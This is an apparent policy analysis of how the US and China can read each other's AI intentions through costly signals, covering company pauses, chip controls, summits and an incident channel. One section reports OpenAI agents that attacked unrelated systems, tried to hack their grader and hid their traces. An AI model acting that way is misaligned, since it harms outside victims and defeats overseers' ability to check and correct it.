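| It ordered the pause | 30% | 5% | 86% |

If Washington has no say in a company's pause, the pause tells Beijing nothing about Washington's intentions. If Washington could have objected, its consent is weak evidence of benign aims, because an expansionist government would have blocked some pauses. If Washington ordered the pause, that is much stronger evidence. But Beijing rarely knows which case applies. If it gives the three cases probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, in that order, its confidence that Washington's aims are benign rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

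Hostile acts are ambiguous in the same way. An expansionist government can take credit for a company's restraint and deny any part in a theft it encouraged, while a security-seeking government may be blamed for the actions of companies it does not control.

### How observers merge companies with governments

Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers read DeepMind's work as a display of American state power. DeepMind is based in London and owned by Google, and neither fact makes it an arm of the US government. Researchers who want money for military AI have a reason to describe foreign progress this way, just as Soviet weapons scientists had a reason to insist that Nixon was cheating. The Chinese researchers' superiors may still base their plans on this description.

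American agencies were more careful in the September 2026 statement that Lim and Kok report. They accused Beijing only of probable "awareness" that six Chinese companies were copying American models, which is a weaker charge than directing them to do it. A company can distill a competitor's model without government help by sending it huge numbers of questions through customer accounts. If Beijing knew and did nothing, it may have approved, or it may have decided that stopping the copying would hurt Chinese industry too much. Even if the charge is true, it fits the middle row of the table, where a company's conduct is only weak evidence of its government's aims.

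The Chinese and US governments have both given foreigners reason to suspect that they closely control private companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. After such interventions, neither government can easily claim to be uninvolved in what its companies do. But a government that can stop a company may not know about or approve of everything the company does.

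### Early company signals

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET treated companies' choices as costly signals. One case study compared OpenAI and Anthropic around the time of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a *system card*, a long document describing the model's dangers and the company's efforts to reduce them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a comparable product, giving up early revenue to avoid starting a race. CSET classed this as an installment cost.

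Anthropic's restraint set the United States back much less than it set Anthropic back, because OpenAI, another American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the lead that Anthropic had passed up. Anthropic then had little reason to keep waiting. A foreign government could learn something about Anthropic from this episode, but little about Washington's intentions, since Washington had neither asked for the restraint nor given anything up.

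CSET noted that commitments on AI can be more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. In 2026, the messages from these two groups conflicted.

### Anthropic's slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed position during 2026. In January, he thought that slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In June, Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on the INF Treaty. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

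In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and companies then agree on limits, and that they also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Puel calls this the first time a laboratory has promised unilateral measures, though modest ones.

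In the essay, Amodei warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and urged Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. The plan is coherent for someone who fears both AI accidents and Chinese dominance, but Beijing sees it as a proposal under which China would also slow down and stay behind.

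On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

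#### How much Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's six-week delay probably shortens its lead over China by far less than six weeks. Using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 1 percent of an eight-month lead, whereas six weeks would be about a sixth. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that smaller-scale work will help the company make up some of the lost time.

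Anthropic announced other measures too, and one of them may matter more than the delay.

| Anthropic's step | Estimated effect | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining at least six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | It expires by itself, in January at the earliest |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, if the practice lasts | Anthropic calls it an experiment and can drop it |
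| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety work | Unknown | Anthropic can move them back |
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | No direct effect on speed | Anthropic can withdraw access, but the evaluators would know |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's two-week figure is for an earlier milestone, so the results are compatible. Both results depend on a model of how AI will speed up its own development that nobody can yet check against experience.

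Anthropic's shares rose by more than 11 percent on the day of the announcement, according to 方 (2026), in *Anthropic推遲次代AI預訓練 自設14天冷卻期防失控*. Other news can move a share price, so this does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. But the company had been public for less than two weeks, and a sharp fall would have been clearer evidence that it had made a sacrifice.

#### Chinese reactions

China's government treated the September essay mainly as a hostile act. Asked about it two days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The commerce ministry also criticized the essay. Officials had an obvious reason to focus on its demand for chip restrictions, because Washington could impose them and they would hurt China whether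 or not any American company slowed down.

Some Chinese scholars had already read Anthropic's calls for restraint as part of a wider strategy. An analysis from Fudan University acknowledged that the June proposal required laboratories in several countries to stop together, with verification, but placed it in a campaign that also included integration with the American defense sector, cybersecurity and policy advocacy. That reading has some basis, since Anthropic sells to the government and lobbies it. But if it is applied consistently, almost nothing Anthropic could propose would count as evidence of good faith.

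The Chinese press covered the November delay more sympathetically. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) called it a costly decision for a company with fresh capital and close competitors. 樊 (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, noted that the delay came as Democrats were regaining control of Congress, which suggests a domestic motive. 凤凰网科技 reported that critics doubted Anthropic's conduct matched its words.

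All three accounts describe the delay as Anthropic's own decision. If Chinese officials see it that way too, they give the US government no credit for Anthropic's restraint, even though the hostile parts of Amodei's essays make them more suspicious of American policy. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because the foreign ministry was answering a reporter's question about the September essay and might have welcomed the delay if someone had asked about it.

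#### What the delay reveals about Anthropic

The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes AI accidents seriously. A company that cared only about winning would have little reason to start its next model late or to take 100 engineers off research that makes its models more capable. It could have published the essays without doing either.

There are other explanations. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position, and a short delay might help persuade legislators to write them. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Anthropic, citing commercial secrets, had redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, considered important in a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A Chinese analyst would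 be even less able to check what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

The delay does not show that Anthropic would accept China being equally strong. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause and says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies three bills that Anthropic supports to hold China back.

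#### What it reveals about Washington

Beijing can learn almost nothing about the US government's aims from Anthropic's delay, because President Trump did not order it. In September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump had played down the idea of government action and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

One company's pause also sets its country back much less than a national pause would. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of China and OpenAI is eight months ahead. If Anthropic stopped for a year while OpenAI carried on, Anthropic might be ruined, but the American lead would shrink by only one month. A national pause of the same length would end the lead. When its leading company pauses, the United States can lose at most that company's advantage over the next American one. An expansionist government could therefore tolerate even a long pause by a single company.

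Lifland wants American AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and the United States to then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan could be a real test of aims, but only if the pause covered every leading American company, which would almost certainly require government action.

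### When a government and a company disagree

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far a company's intentions can differ from its government's. When Anthropic would not give the military unrestricted use of Claude, the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

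The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

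The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use could come from either type of government, but the dispute should make rivals discount American companies' promises about military use, because the Pentagon can punish a company whose limits get in its way and look for another supplier. Beijing would learn more from a limit that the Pentagon had accepted in writing than from a company's promise.

The dispute is also evidence that American companies are not instruments of the state. A government that controlled Anthropic would not have needed to blacklist it and fight it in two courts. A suspicious Chinese official could reply that the government is winning. That official would learn from the case what Washington wants from AI companies, and would doubt that any of them can refuse for long.

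### Chinese companies' promises and open models

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI joined Western developers in pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drafted by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Government ministries had guided the alliance's founding, so these commitments are closer to state policy than purely private pledges would be.

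But SemiAnalysis found published safety results for less than 4 percent of leading Chinese companies' models. Many of those models came out before the commitments, so the figure doesn't measure how well companies kept them, but it suggests that the companies did not routinely publish safety results. The commitments would be better evidence of Beijing's own concern if it had named or penalized the companies that fell short. Because it did not, an American official could conclude that Beijing likes the promises but does not care much whether companies keep them.

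Chinese companies have given up more by releasing powerful open models. A developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it, whereas a state can easily reverse most other AI signals. A state planning to surprise its rivals would not want its companies to give away the models its plan depended on.

A government might not mind if its AI companies gave away some models, because a company can publish one version and keep a stronger one for itself or the army. Open release can also spread dangerous abilities to people no government controls, so it is a poor way to show concern about catastrophe. It is at least as consistent with a company trying to win users despite a chip shortage as with a government trying to reassure anyone.

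Beijing itself has nevertheless endorsed openness. Castillo and Chan report that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community. A change of policy would therefore be informative but hard to interpret. If Beijing stopped companies from releasing their strongest models, it might have become more worried about misuse, or it might have begun to see the models as weapons. American officials could distinguish between these explanations more easily if China published the test results behind the decision.

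### When models attack without orders

In 2026 foreign governments also had to consider the possibility that neither a state nor a company had intended an attack. The worst known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. According to Puel, the agents also hid their traces. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

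The victim in this case was an American company's business partner, and the economic damage was small. An attack on a Chinese power company would have looked much more threatening. Chinese investigators would have traced it to computers belonging to a company with close ties to Washington and found software that concealed what it was doing. They could reasonably have suspected a state operation. An American explanation that the model had acted by itself would have been cheap talk, because an expansionist government could use the same excuse for a deliberate attack.

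The response to an incident can reveal more than the attack itself. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), called such temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company's pause would not satisfy a foreign victim, which would want the company's government to open the records to outside examiners and punish negligence. A government that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to do this, because the records could expose it.

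### Making a company's act count as the state's

Under rules set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, a state is responsible for private conduct that it directs or controls, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Ayatollah Khomeini's approval had turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Assigning responsibility under these rules is easier than working out a state's motives. A company's restraint can reassure a rival state only if the company's own government also gives something up.

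Official endorsement is the easiest way for a government to adopt a company's act as its own, but it usually reveals the least about the government's intentions. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's signature makes the accord partly the government's own act. But the government was not asking anyone to slow down, so an expansionist president could have signed it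 too.

A government would reveal more about its intentions by giving AI companies legal permission to coordinate. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. American competition law, for example, may prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products. If Washington exempted a joint slowdown, it would spend no money, but it would allow all the frontier American companies to slow down at once, so an expansionist government would have good reason to refuse.

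Amodei proposes going further with a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait mostly disadvantages Anthropic against other American companies, but a law would bind them all and put the country at risk of losing ground to China. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about half of an eight-month lead. In the earlier example with 50 percent trust, a convincing first step had to risk between 40 and 67 percent of the stake. The comparison is rough, because a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would count four months as a much smaller share of the stake. Even so, this is the only measure in Amodei's essays that might be risky enough for an expansionist government to refuse.

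The White House is considering whether to make its accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it did, Beijing would still have reason to doubt that Washington would enforce the accord against a company it relied on to stay ahead. A fine that a leading company could easily afford would not remove that doubt. An order to withdraw a model because its developer had skipped the waiting period would be more convincing, especially if a Chinese competitor stood to gain.

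China could respond to the copying accusations by investigating the six companies and punishing any that had broken the rules of American services. Beijing would lose some of the benefits of copying and anger firms it needs, and American officials would then have evidence that "awareness" did not mean approval. But Beijing has little incentive to do this while it calls the charge groundless and chip controls leave its companies short of computing power, so its inaction is weak evidence that it wants dominance.

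## The record: US–China reassurance moves on AI since 2023

The most direct evidence of American and Chinese intentions is the actions of the two governments, rather than those of their companies. Since 2023, both governments have signed a declaration on AI risks, affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In that time, the US government has also repeatedly tightened and loosened its controls on the chips that China needs for frontier AI.

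### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

On November 1, 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The declaration committed them to cooperate but set no specific obligations. China was not among the governments that agreed the next day to work with leading companies on testing new models before release.

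Two weeks later, President Biden and President Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

The one-day AI talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Washington sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

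On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was already American policy, so Washington gave up nothing. Beijing had not said it publicly before, and four months earlier it had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both governments published the commitment, which made it harder to deny later. But even an expansionist government could accept such a rule, and the statement did not stop either military from using AI to find targets or detect attacks.

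### China's proposals of 2025

The two governments' public positions on AI diverged after Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025, China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, but the United States refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China released an action plan for global AI governance. China offered to host the organization but did not offer to limit any model or open any laboratory to inspection. A government might make such a proposal because it wanted safety, or because it wanted to write the rules and win customers in poorer countries.

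That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A day earlier, Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration therefore objected to global authority over AI but left room for agreements on particular dangers.

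### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build what they called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits their meetings in May and September with new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts, and better communication about AI risks. Formal talks on AI began only in September.

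#### The first dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held those talks in New York on September 20. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks gave it a regular place on senior officials' agenda. It also meant that either side could offer cooperation on AI in exchange for tariff cuts, which would make that cooperation weaker evidence of concern about AI.

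Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent said afterward that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. He wanted them to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. He also blamed OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents", for the attack on Hugging Face, and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. His statement would make it harder for Washington to excuse a future attack on China by saying that a model had acted alone.

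#### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two AI powers should build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. In public, though, Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes.

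The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

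The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

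#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he described a narrower agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives both versions.

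The first version, read literally, would ban the guns on some American warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. The second would let a general approve an operation and leave AI to choose thousands of targets.

The Chinese account does not mention military AI. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But Beijing published its 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons and has not published this one, so it would lose less by ignoring it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained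 how the agreement would work.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and He Lifeng attended the Trump–Xi meeting, so officials could have discussed AI there. But neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks describe a separate round.

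This silence is some evidence that no formal round took place. China's commerce ministry announced the September dialogue within four days. Ng reports that the ministry also announced, within six days, the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, a November 13 video conference about tariffs. The ministry would probably have announced a second AI dialogue too, unless the two sides had agreed to keep it quiet.

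There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On November 10 Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) described it as something he hoped to build with China. Neither government has said who would answer a call. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union got their hotline running 71 days after signing the agreement for it. By early December 2026, more than 71 days had passed since the agreement on the AI channel. The channel may be operating in secret, but there is little reason to hide one meant to calm a crisis.

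### What each move cost

The table applies the five-question test, which covers what each type of state would lose by taking a step, whether a state could fake or reverse the step, and whether the rival would notice it.

| Move | What the two sides gave up | Could an expansionist state do it too? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing specific | Yes | Washington refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 |
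| Geneva talks, May 2024 | A day of officials' time | Yes | No second round under Biden |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | China gave up some ambiguity | Yes, and outsiders could not check that it complied | Neither side announced any means of checking |
| China's proposals, July 2025 | Nothing military | Yes, to gain influence | Washington rejected global governance of AI |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Nothing known on AI | Yes | AI talks four months later |
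| First AI dialogue, September 20, 2026 | Very little | Yes | An agreement to continue, within a week |
| Regular dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Some freedom to stay silent after an accident | Yes, by not using the channel | No public sign by early December that either was operating |
| Military AI agreement, November 19, 2026 | Perhaps fully autonomous major attacks | Yes, and it could cheat in secret | Only Washington has described it |

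Both a security-seeking government and an expansionist one could safely take every step in the table. The United States or China could reverse any of them within days. Each would notice if the other stopped attending meetings, but neither could see whether the other's military kept people involved in its decisions. By this test, none of the eight moves is a costly signal of intentions.

The nuclear statement comes closest to costly reassurance, because both governments published it and China had avoided saying it before. The incident channel could become a stronger example if one side used it to report something embarrassing.

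### Why a hotline needs less trust

The channel can be useful even if it reveals nothing about what either government wants. *Crisis communication* is contact meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a war, and two governments can want it even when each is convinced the other is hostile. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which messages had taken hours to arrive. They still did not trust each other's aims, but both had reason to fear a war that neither had chosen.

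The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists both American models and a Chinese one, Kimi K3, that have recently acted outside the limits of their tests. Each government can therefore expect that it will someday have to explain such an incident, and that it will need the other to explain one.

A government could claim over the hotline that a model had acted alone even if officials had ordered the attack, so the claim by itself would still do little to reassure the other side. Technical details would help more, because the victim could check them. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could say which machines the agents were using and how to shut them out, and China would quickly see whether the advice worked.

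A warning that comes before the victim has noticed anything is even more informative. Suppose that 90 percent of such break-ins are accidents and 10 percent are deliberate, and that a government would give early warning of 60 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, to disguise them as accidents. A warning should then raise the victim's confidence that the break-in was an accident from 90 to 98 percent, while the absence of a warning should lower it to 80 percent. So once a channel for warnings exists, a government that promises to warn its rival and then fails to may end up less trusted than if it had promised nothing.

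Governments may still hesitate to use the channel, because a warning would reveal what a model can do and that its owner lost control of it. Washington also might not learn of a company's accident in time to warn Beijing. Berkowitz notes that the two sides have not made clear which incidents warrant using the channel or what information they would share. An American official could therefore sincerely consider a break-in too minor to report, while a Chinese official could suspect a cover-up.

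The channel also works only if someone answers. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take their calls. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders have sometimes treated contact as a favor to withhold from a country that has offended them, while American officials have wanted it most when relations are worst. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. Regular test calls would be a modest way to build that habit.

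Crisis communication can also make reassurance easier. A state needs less trust to show restraint first when its rival is less likely to mistake that restraint for racing. A channel that prevented such mistakes could therefore make a cautious first step worthwhile, even if neither state had learned anything about the other's aims.

### Chip controls as signals

Chip controls have affected China's AI companies much more than any of the joint statements. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and has changed its policy many times since.

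| Date | American step | Nearest diplomatic event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightened the 2022 controls | Two weeks before Bletchley |
| December 2024 | Restricted advanced memory chips and blacklisted 140 more organizations, most of them Chinese | Two weeks after the nuclear statement |
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules | During a tariff war |
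| July 2025 | Said it would allow H20 sales again | A month after trade talks in London |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government | Less than six weeks after Trump and Xi met in South Korea |
| November 16, 2026 | Restricted chips further, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent | Three days before Shenzhen |

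The timing looks deliberate but may not be. Officials take months to write such rules, and with so many rules and meetings, some were bound to fall close together. Domestic politics may also help explain the November curbs, since an administration that wanted to look tough at home had a reason to act whatever it thought about Shenzhen.

Either type of government could want these controls, so imposing them reveals little. Loosening them could reveal more, because it gives up part of the American lead, which an expansionist government would be reluctant to do.

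The United States wasted much of the H20 sales' potential to reassure China by how it explained them. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This made sales that might have looked like restraint look like a plan to make China dependent. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Because Washington took a share of the revenue from later sales, Beijing could also conclude that the American government wanted the money.

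The reversals also reduce what Beijing can learn from any single decision. A government that cared only about military risk would probably not have blocked a chip in April and released it in July, and one determined to stop China from ever catching up would not have allowed sales of the H200. The record fits an administration with several aims and factions. Bessent himself described differences between the Treasury's views on chips and Lutnick's, though he later played them down. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a relaxation reflects which faction won the latest argument in Washington and may be reversed after the next one.

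A stable limit would be easier for Beijing to interpret. In November 2026, Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. If Washington kept that ceiling for several years, neither lowering it to punish China nor raising it for money, Beijing would have better evidence that American aims were limited. This would be a form of the steady, limited containment Yoder describes, with the same drawback that a security-seeking China might still take it as hostility, especially since a fixed ceiling becomes stricter as newer chips appear.

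Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he said were probably many years behind. If China doesn't much want the chips America is selling, that weakens the suspicion that it will cooperate only until it has the chips it needs. The suspicion may still be right, because Chinese companies could want the better chips they had been renting abroad.

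### American and Chinese readings

Chinese officials and state media have interpreted the talks and the chip controls together. On November 12, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) said that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. The newspaper still supported dialogue, as did the foreign ministry, which called it an "important pathway" in September, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

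Bessent treats cooperation on accidents and competition for the lead as separate matters. He said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Xi's remark about guarding against each other suggests that Beijing sees the competition as part of the danger.

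Both positions are coherent, but each side looks insincere to the other. When the United States offers a hotline and then cuts off access to rented chips, it seems to Chinese officials to want protection from accidents while it pursues dominance. American officials see China answer every safety proposal with a complaint about chips, and it seems to them to care more about catching up than about safety. A sincere government could act in either of these ways, and so could an insincere one.

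Trump's attitude to rules is similarly ambiguous. The Straits Times reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that in November he still opposed worldwide regulation of AI. A security-seeking president who expected China to cheat might say the same. The German Marshall Fund notes that his administration has set up a nominally voluntary but forceful review of new models before release, so he does not object to every check on American companies. But by rejecting global rules, he also rejects one way China might eventually confirm what those companies are doing.

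The November curbs show that the talks can survive a dispute. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the détente. Yet Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi gave up little by doing so, and the welcome revealed nothing about AI, but it suggests that Beijing had decided not to let the curbs spoil the summit.

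### The case that the talks are more than cheap talk

The best evidence in favor of the talks is that they continued. In 2022 and 2024, Beijing responded to American actions over Taiwan by suspending talks on military and nuclear matters. In the autumn of 2026 it had several occasions to do the same over AI. Twelve days before the first dialogue, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Beijing complained but kept meeting, giving up a form of protest it had often used.

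Trump also gave up a little. He had denounced efforts to constrain AI as a help to China, but then agreed with China to discuss the technology's risks and to report accidents. His critics can now accuse him of inconsistency. Berkowitz sees the pact as an acknowledgment that the United States has a serious competitor.

Regular meetings between technical officials could also help the two governments find out whether they share a fear of disaster. A shared fear would reduce how much trust each needs in the other. Officials would learn more about this from comparing test results for a year than from reading each other's speeches.

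Both governments had reasons besides AI to keep meeting, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027. George Chen, the consultant, told Ng that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting there could build trust. If the leaders were meeting mainly about tariffs and soybeans, the survival of the AI talks is evidence that both valued the trade relationship. An expansionist state that expected to win the race, or needed time to catch up, would also have kept talking.

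By a rough calculation, the talks should have done little to change either side's mind. If 90 percent of security-seeking governments and 80 percent of expansionist ones would have joined the talks and kept attending, a rival that began with 50 percent trust should now have 53 percent. These figures are guesses, but the gap between them would have to be very wide to raise trust to near the 67 percent required in the first threshold example.

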